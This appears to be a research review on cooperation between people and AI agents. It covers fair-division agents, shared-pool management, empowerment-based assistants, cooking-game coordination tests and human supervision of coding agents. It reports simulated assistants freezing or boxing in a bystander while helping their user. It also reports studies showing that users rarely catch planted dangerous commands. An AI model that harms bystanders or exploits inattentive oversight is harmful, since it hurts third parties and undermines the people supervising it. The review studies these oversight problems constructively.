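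The agent learned its rule with neural networks that imitated how people had played and voted. The researchers then tested the rule with new people, used the results to improve the imitations, and trained the agent again. The final rule pays people mainly according to the fraction of their coins they invest, but gives almost nothing to anyone who invests less than about half.

New participants played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted for the one they wanted to play again. A rule's chance of being used in the final rounds equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The agent's rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against payment by coins invested, and 54.5 per cent against payment by fraction invested. When the poorer players had only 2 coins each, it won 47.4 per cent against payment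 by fraction invested, which is not reliably different from an even split.

Koster and colleagues also trained a second agent with simulated players that tried only to earn as much as they could. Its rule paid most of the money to the three poorer players, but rich players soon stopped investing and everyone had less to share. In the vote, 57.2 per cent of people preferred the first agent's rule, even though the second favoured three of the four players. When all four players started with equal amounts, the two rules were about equally popular, so training with imitations of people mattered only when the players started out unequal.

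In a test described in the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), 63.3 per cent of 244 new players preferred the agent's rule for dividing the fund over a human referee. The 61 referees were former players who had practised for about an hour and were paid £2 for every vote they won. They tended to give poorer players too little credit for investing most of what they had.

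### Keeping a shared pool alive

In the investment game, the agent can treat every round separately. A fishery or a loan fund is harder to manage, because what people take now affects how much is left later. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the agent a pool of 200 units to share among four players over 40 rounds. Each player keeps some of what they receive and returns the rest to the pool, where the returned amount grows by 40 per cent. The pool cannot exceed 200 units, and the game ends early if it runs out.

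If everyone receives the same amount, people can keep it all and rely on the others to refill the pool. Giving each person an amount in proportion to what they returned last time removes that temptation, but it permanently excludes anyone who returns nothing in one round, because they receive nothing in the next and then have nothing to return.

The agent learned to be more generous when the pool was full and to briefly cut off players who returned little. Forty groups played under this policy and 40 under each of three fixed rules.

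| How the pool is shared | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | 5% |
| In proportion to what players returned | 60% | 0% |
| An even mixture of these two rules | 30% | 30% |
| By the learned agent | 65% | About 36% |

With the agent, players kept about 150 per cent more in total than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. They also shared it more evenly, even though the agent was not rewarded for equality. This is probably because a player who is out of the game cannot help refill the pool. The agent had a smaller advantage in keeping everyone in the game, which it did about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the mixture.

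### Who chose the goal?

In the pool game, the researchers chose to reward the agent for the players' total earnings, which don't reflect who gets the money or whether people like the rule. After studying the agent's policy, they wrote a simpler version that they could explain. It kept the pool going equally well, and players preferred it. People evidently judge a rule by more than the total earnings it produces, and they may value knowing what they have to do to get paid.

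In the voting study, Koster and colleagues argued instead that a majority vote spares researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from having to decide what a fair division is. This moves part of the choice to the people affected, but the researchers still decided that a majority vote should count, recruited the voters online in the UK and the US, and gave them ten rounds with each rule to make up their minds.

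Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority can use such a system against a minority. They consider the danger smaller in their game, where the disadvantaged players are the majority. For other uses, they suggest that the agent's objective could include protections for minorities, as laws do. The rich player also had some protection in this game because the others needed their investment. A minority that contributes little to the fund would not have that leverage. The researchers say they do not support "AI government". They see the method as a way to develop policies, which elected representatives would then decide whether to adopt.

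McKee and colleagues let each player veto suggestions, but the players had no say in the agent's goal. The researchers suggest that people should perhaps be able to opt out of dealing with such an agent entirely. They leave open who should direct and pay for these systems, and call for methods that let the affected communities take part.

### When help for one person limits another

An agent can avoid choosing a goal for people by giving them more options. Du and colleagues do this using empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. This becomes difficult when people share a space. Suppose a robot moves a box out of its user's doorway and leaves it in front of someone else's. The user could reach one room before and can now reach four, which raises their empowerment by 2 bits. The other person could reach four rooms and can now reach two, a loss of 1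 bit. If the robot's objective includes only its user's options, the move counts as a success.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures how often this happens in simulation. A user and a bystander walk towards changing targets on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes, while an assistant learns to help the user. The bystander's loss is

J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's empowerment, added up over a game. If the result is positive, the bystander would have had more influence with an assistant that acted at random. The researchers tested two kinds of assistant, one that increases the user's empowerment and one that infers the user's target, in 100 random layouts for each level of ability.

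| What the assistant can do | Layouts with a loss: empowerment | Layouts with a loss: inferred target |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Greater ability did not always mean more harm, because an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. But when the assistant could also freeze the bystander, the harm depended heavily on its goal. The researchers think the assistant that pursued the user's target froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant already accounted for random movement by the bystander, so it had less reason to freeze them.

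The assistants sometimes caused a loss by not acting. In one layout, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user. This counts as a loss only because the assistant is compared with one that moves boxes at random and sometimes frees the bystander by accident, rather than with one that does nothing. The percentages also count every loss, however small, and the simulated bystanders could not object or learn to keep out of the way.

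The researchers tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's reward in 106 layouts where the original assistant had caused a loss. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer targets. The combined reward can also still lead the assistant to harm the bystander. In the doorway example, moving the box gives the user 2 bits of empowerment and takes 1 from the bystander, so an assistant that weights them equally would still move it. Giving the bystander more than twice the user's weight would prevent this, but the researchers see no objective way to decide whose options should count for more.

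## Do findings from games hold in real work?

Most of the evidence comes from people playing short games with agents built for an experiment. Some studies also tested the same agents with simulated human partners, so we can check how well simulations predict results with real people. It is harder to check whether results from games hold in real work, because there are few field tests. Most of the evidence from daily use concerns agents that write software.

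### Do simulated partners predict people?

The method that does best with simulated partners often does best with people too. In Kang and colleagues' tests, state blocking came first in all five kitchens, both with human proxies and with people. Zhang and colleagues' CECP agents had the highest average score with both proxies and people, although people played in only two of the five kitchens. Carroll and colleagues' proxy-trained agent came first with a proxy, but with people it was clearly ahead in only three of the five kitchens.

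Simulated tests can wrongly rank the agents below first place. In Kang and colleagues' study, FCP agents did better than E3T agents in cross-play, but people did much better with E3T agents.

| | FCP | E3T |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play score in Counter Circuit | 107 | 38 |
| Cross-play score in Coordination Ring | 166 | 98 |
| Cross-play score in Cramped Room | 227 | 165 |
| Cross-play score in Forced Coordination | 140 | 105 |
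| Deliveries per game with people, all five kitchens | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The same thing happened in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, where E3T agents scored lower than CEC agents in cross-play but higher with people. Training with partly random partners may prepare E3T agents well for people who hesitate or press the wrong key, but poorly for trained agents with fixed behavior. Neither study tested this explanation.

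Kang and colleagues report that scores were generally lower with people than with simulated partners, and attribute this to differences in how much the players had played Overcooked before. It is hard to say how far scores fall, because the simulated games ran for a fixed number of steps and the games with people ran for 60 seconds, so the scores are not directly comparable.

Simulated partners may resemble skilled players more than beginners. A CECP agent predicts the next state of the kitchen, so Zhang and colleagues could check how often it correctly predicted its partner's movements. It did better than chance with people, although it had trained only with simulated partners. Its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores, which the researchers take as a sign that skilled players are easier to predict. Accurate predictions could also raise scores by helping the agent coordinate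 with its partner. If the researchers are right, agents are least prepared for beginners, who probably need the most help.

### What a one-minute game can show

Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use Overcooked, and say that almost all vary only the partners. A shared test makes studies easier to compare, but many agents trained in one kitchen fail when someone moves the pots. A high score in the Counter Circuit kitchen is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do on any other task.

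The games are also very short. Each participant in Kang and colleagues' study played 35 one-minute games, one with each method in each kitchen. When a pair delivers about three soups per game, one more soup raises its score by a third. The gap between the two best methods is about one soup in every three games. An average over many games can still reveal such a difference, but it is weak evidence of what a particular person would notice.

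Zero-shot coordination is about first encounters, so short games are a suitable way to study it. At work, people may use the same agent for months, which gives them time to learn its habits and also to become bored or careless. In a short game, an agent that people understand immediately has an advantage over one that works better once people have practiced with it.

Many participants are crowd workers, recruited online and paid a small amount. They usually have little to lose if the team does badly, and no professional knowledge of the task. But they are not necessarily a worse source of data than other volunteers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed software developers recruited through a paid research platform or through social media posts and referrals. After checking for duplicates, bots and careless answers, they kept 79 of 91 responses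 from the platform but only 124 of 492 from social media and referrals. One rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that a language model wrote it.

Some researchers also remove the agent's speed advantage, as Paleja and colleagues did by making both cooks move in step. The score then measures coordination better, but the experiment leaves out a problem that people face outside the laboratory, where the agent may take several actions before they have understood the first.

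### On the road and in the warehouse

In November 2022, researchers put 100 cars with controllers trained by reinforcement learning into rush-hour traffic on a motorway near Nashville. They wanted to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form when each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front. The team described the test in *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a post on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research blog.

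The controller adjusted the car's speed through its adaptive cruise control. It needed only the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The driver still steered and changed lanes, and could take back control of the speed by braking. The controller had trained in simulation on recorded traffic, with a reward that also counted the fuel used by the cars behind. Otherwise it might have learned to save its own car's fuel by making those cars use more.

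Cameras above the road recorded the traffic, and the researchers estimated fuel use from the cars' movements. Vehicles close behind a controlled car appeared to use less fuel. The comparison was not randomised, so differences in traffic could explain part of the effect. The test shows that a learned controller can share a real car with a driver when the division of control is simple and fixed in advance. Traffic measurements cannot show whether drivers understood what the controller was doing or would have noticed a mistake.

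Warehouses need closer cooperation, because robots and people have to meet at the right shelf at the right time. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022) trained a manager policy that assigns each worker's next goal, together with policies for the workers. The system collected items faster than several rules the industry uses.

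However, the human pickers were simulated, and their policies were trained along with the rest of the system. The result shows that reinforcement learning can find good plans for a warehouse, but not that those plans would work with real people. A real picker may take a break, know that an aisle is blocked, or ignore an instruction that seems pointless. The manager was trained only with partners that learned alongside it, much like a self-play agent in the cooking game.

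### Supervising an agent that writes software

Language-model agents are now the most widely used agents trained partly by reinforcement learning. A coding agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, then reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry it out. The person mainly supervises but can also write code.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions on what to do, but only 20 per cent of those on how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. This agent runs at its own speed rather than its user's, so people have to choose what to check.

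At the start of 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users could switch to automatic approval, and could interrupt the agent at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how their behaviour varied with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also became more common, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

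Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check every action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people approve fewer actions because they have moved their attention to where it is more useful.

The same figures could also result from people paying less attention. A user can stop a bad action by refusing it when the agent asks permission, but has to interrupt when approval is automatic. Suppose an agent attempts 100 bad actions under each arrangement, and a user refuses 14 of them when asked but interrupts only 9 when not asked. Interruptions would go up even though the user stopped fewer bad actions.

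Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push new users towards approving each action. The most experienced users also use the agent unusually often. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the analysis appeared the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Part of the difference may therefore come from who keeps using the agent rather than from what people learn by using it.

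Interruptions also seem to make up only about a tenth of the times users push back against coding agents. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to make their records public. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, and in another 45.7 per cent they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The second figure is approximate because a language model classified these responses.

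*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes this as a loop. The developer monitors the agent, reviews the result, and then either sends a new instruction or fixes the problem by hand. Developers tend to fix it themselves when the change is simple or when they expect more instructions to take longer. They also record what they learn in lasting instructions for the agent, which players in most cooking-game experiments could not do.

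An agent can also involve the person again by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues, whose sessions also came mostly from Claude Code, say that agents rarely stop to ask. These findings can both be true, because users rarely interrupt either. Neither shows whether the agent asks at the right moments.

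### Do people notice a dangerous action?

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 per cent if that share of the requests were harmless. Researchers also need to know how many bad actions users catch.

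The company therefore had an outside vendor run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A game of one or two minutes would have been too short to show this decline.

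These results call for some caution because Anthropic published them in support of its decision to replace most permission prompts with an automated check. The testers also had less reason to be careful, since they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. But the test measured behavior rather than self-reports, and the failure rate was so high that real users would have to be far more attentive to catch most dangerous commands.

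People seem to look more closely at plans than at single commands. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, which fits the idea that people save their attention for decisions where their judgement matters most. But a plan is also more likely than a single command to differ from what the person wanted, so the higher rejection rate does not prove that people read plans more carefully.

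Careful review of the finished code does not make up for careless approval, because a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code. Among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Knowing about the risk was evidently not enough to make people careful, although heavy users may be more likely both to hear about incidents and to tire of approval prompts.

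Baumann and colleagues found that people kept 65 per cent of the code an agent wrote when it wrote practically everything, compared with 56 per cent when they shared the writing. They note that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. A security scanner found 3.8 times as many problems per line in the sessions where the agent wrote practically everything as in code written by people, and 3.2 times as many as in code written jointly. The tasks may have differed, but this result makes it hard to treat the share of code people keep as a sign of its quality.

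The best evidence for the more favourable view concerns people who know the subject of their task. In Anthropic's study of expertise, experts gave the agent more to do with each instruction, which led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices. About 15 per cent of novice sessions showed firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 per cent of sessions with people at intermediate level or above. The differences remained when the researchers compared similar tasks.

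However, a language model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent more often than the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well for other reasons might have made its user look more expert. The study also measured knowledge of the task, which is different from experience with the agent.

Approving every action appears to be a weak safeguard, so people may lose little by giving it up, but they may still supervise poorly afterwards. Researchers could test this by planting the same harmless test commands in sessions with and without automatic approval and counting how many of the commands people stop in each. Until someone does this with experienced users on their own projects, a rising interruption rate is only indirect evidence of good oversight.

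Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said that agents reduced their workload, but many also found supervising them mentally demanding. When asked what would make them allow agents more autonomy, they said reliability, and more than half of the answers also included clear limits, visible actions or a way to undo what an agent had done, which reduces the need to catch mistakes in advance.

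### Advice for teams, and tests of it

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) tested language-model agents with people on three kinds of office work: planning trips, analysing tables of data and writing overviews of related research. Neither side had to wait for a turn, unlike game cooks who move in step. When the work led to a finished result, users judged collaboration better than a fully autonomous agent in 86 per cent of cases for travel planning, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for research overviews.

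These figures leave out attempts that produced no result. They also compare the pair with the agent alone but not with the person alone, so they cannot establish synergy. The agents date from 2024, and newer ones may gain less from human help.

There is more advice about such teams than evidence. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) presents 24 guidelines based on a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 studies. They cover every stage of a team's work, from forming the team to recording what its members learned. Some are for the agent, such as telling teammates about its abilities and limits, and others are for the person, the team's designer or the organisation.

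Ten more experts then assessed whether the guidelines were relevant, clear and helpful for thinking of practical steps, and Yurrita and colleagues used their answers to cut the list from 27 to 24. Expert opinion can catch vague or impractical advice, but it cannot show that following the guidelines helps teams do better. Earlier experiments with other kinds of agent give some idea of what to expect from four of them.

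| Guideline | Nearest experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train people to work with the agent | Lange and colleagues, logistics task | More robust teamwork, less certain gain in score |
| Make the agent's work visible to the team | Paleja and colleagues, Minecraft | Better predictions, but experts built more slowly |
| Adapt to the person | TALENTS, cooking game | Higher team scores |
| Be open about the role of AI | Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | Less cooperation with the algorithm |

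Sensible advice can therefore have a cost, which an organisation should know about before it judges whether a team is working well.

The guidelines also recommend regular audits of teams. An organisation could base part of an audit on the test with planted commands, by occasionally showing staff a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and recording how many refuse it. This would measure how its own employees respond at work, which a cooking game cannot do.
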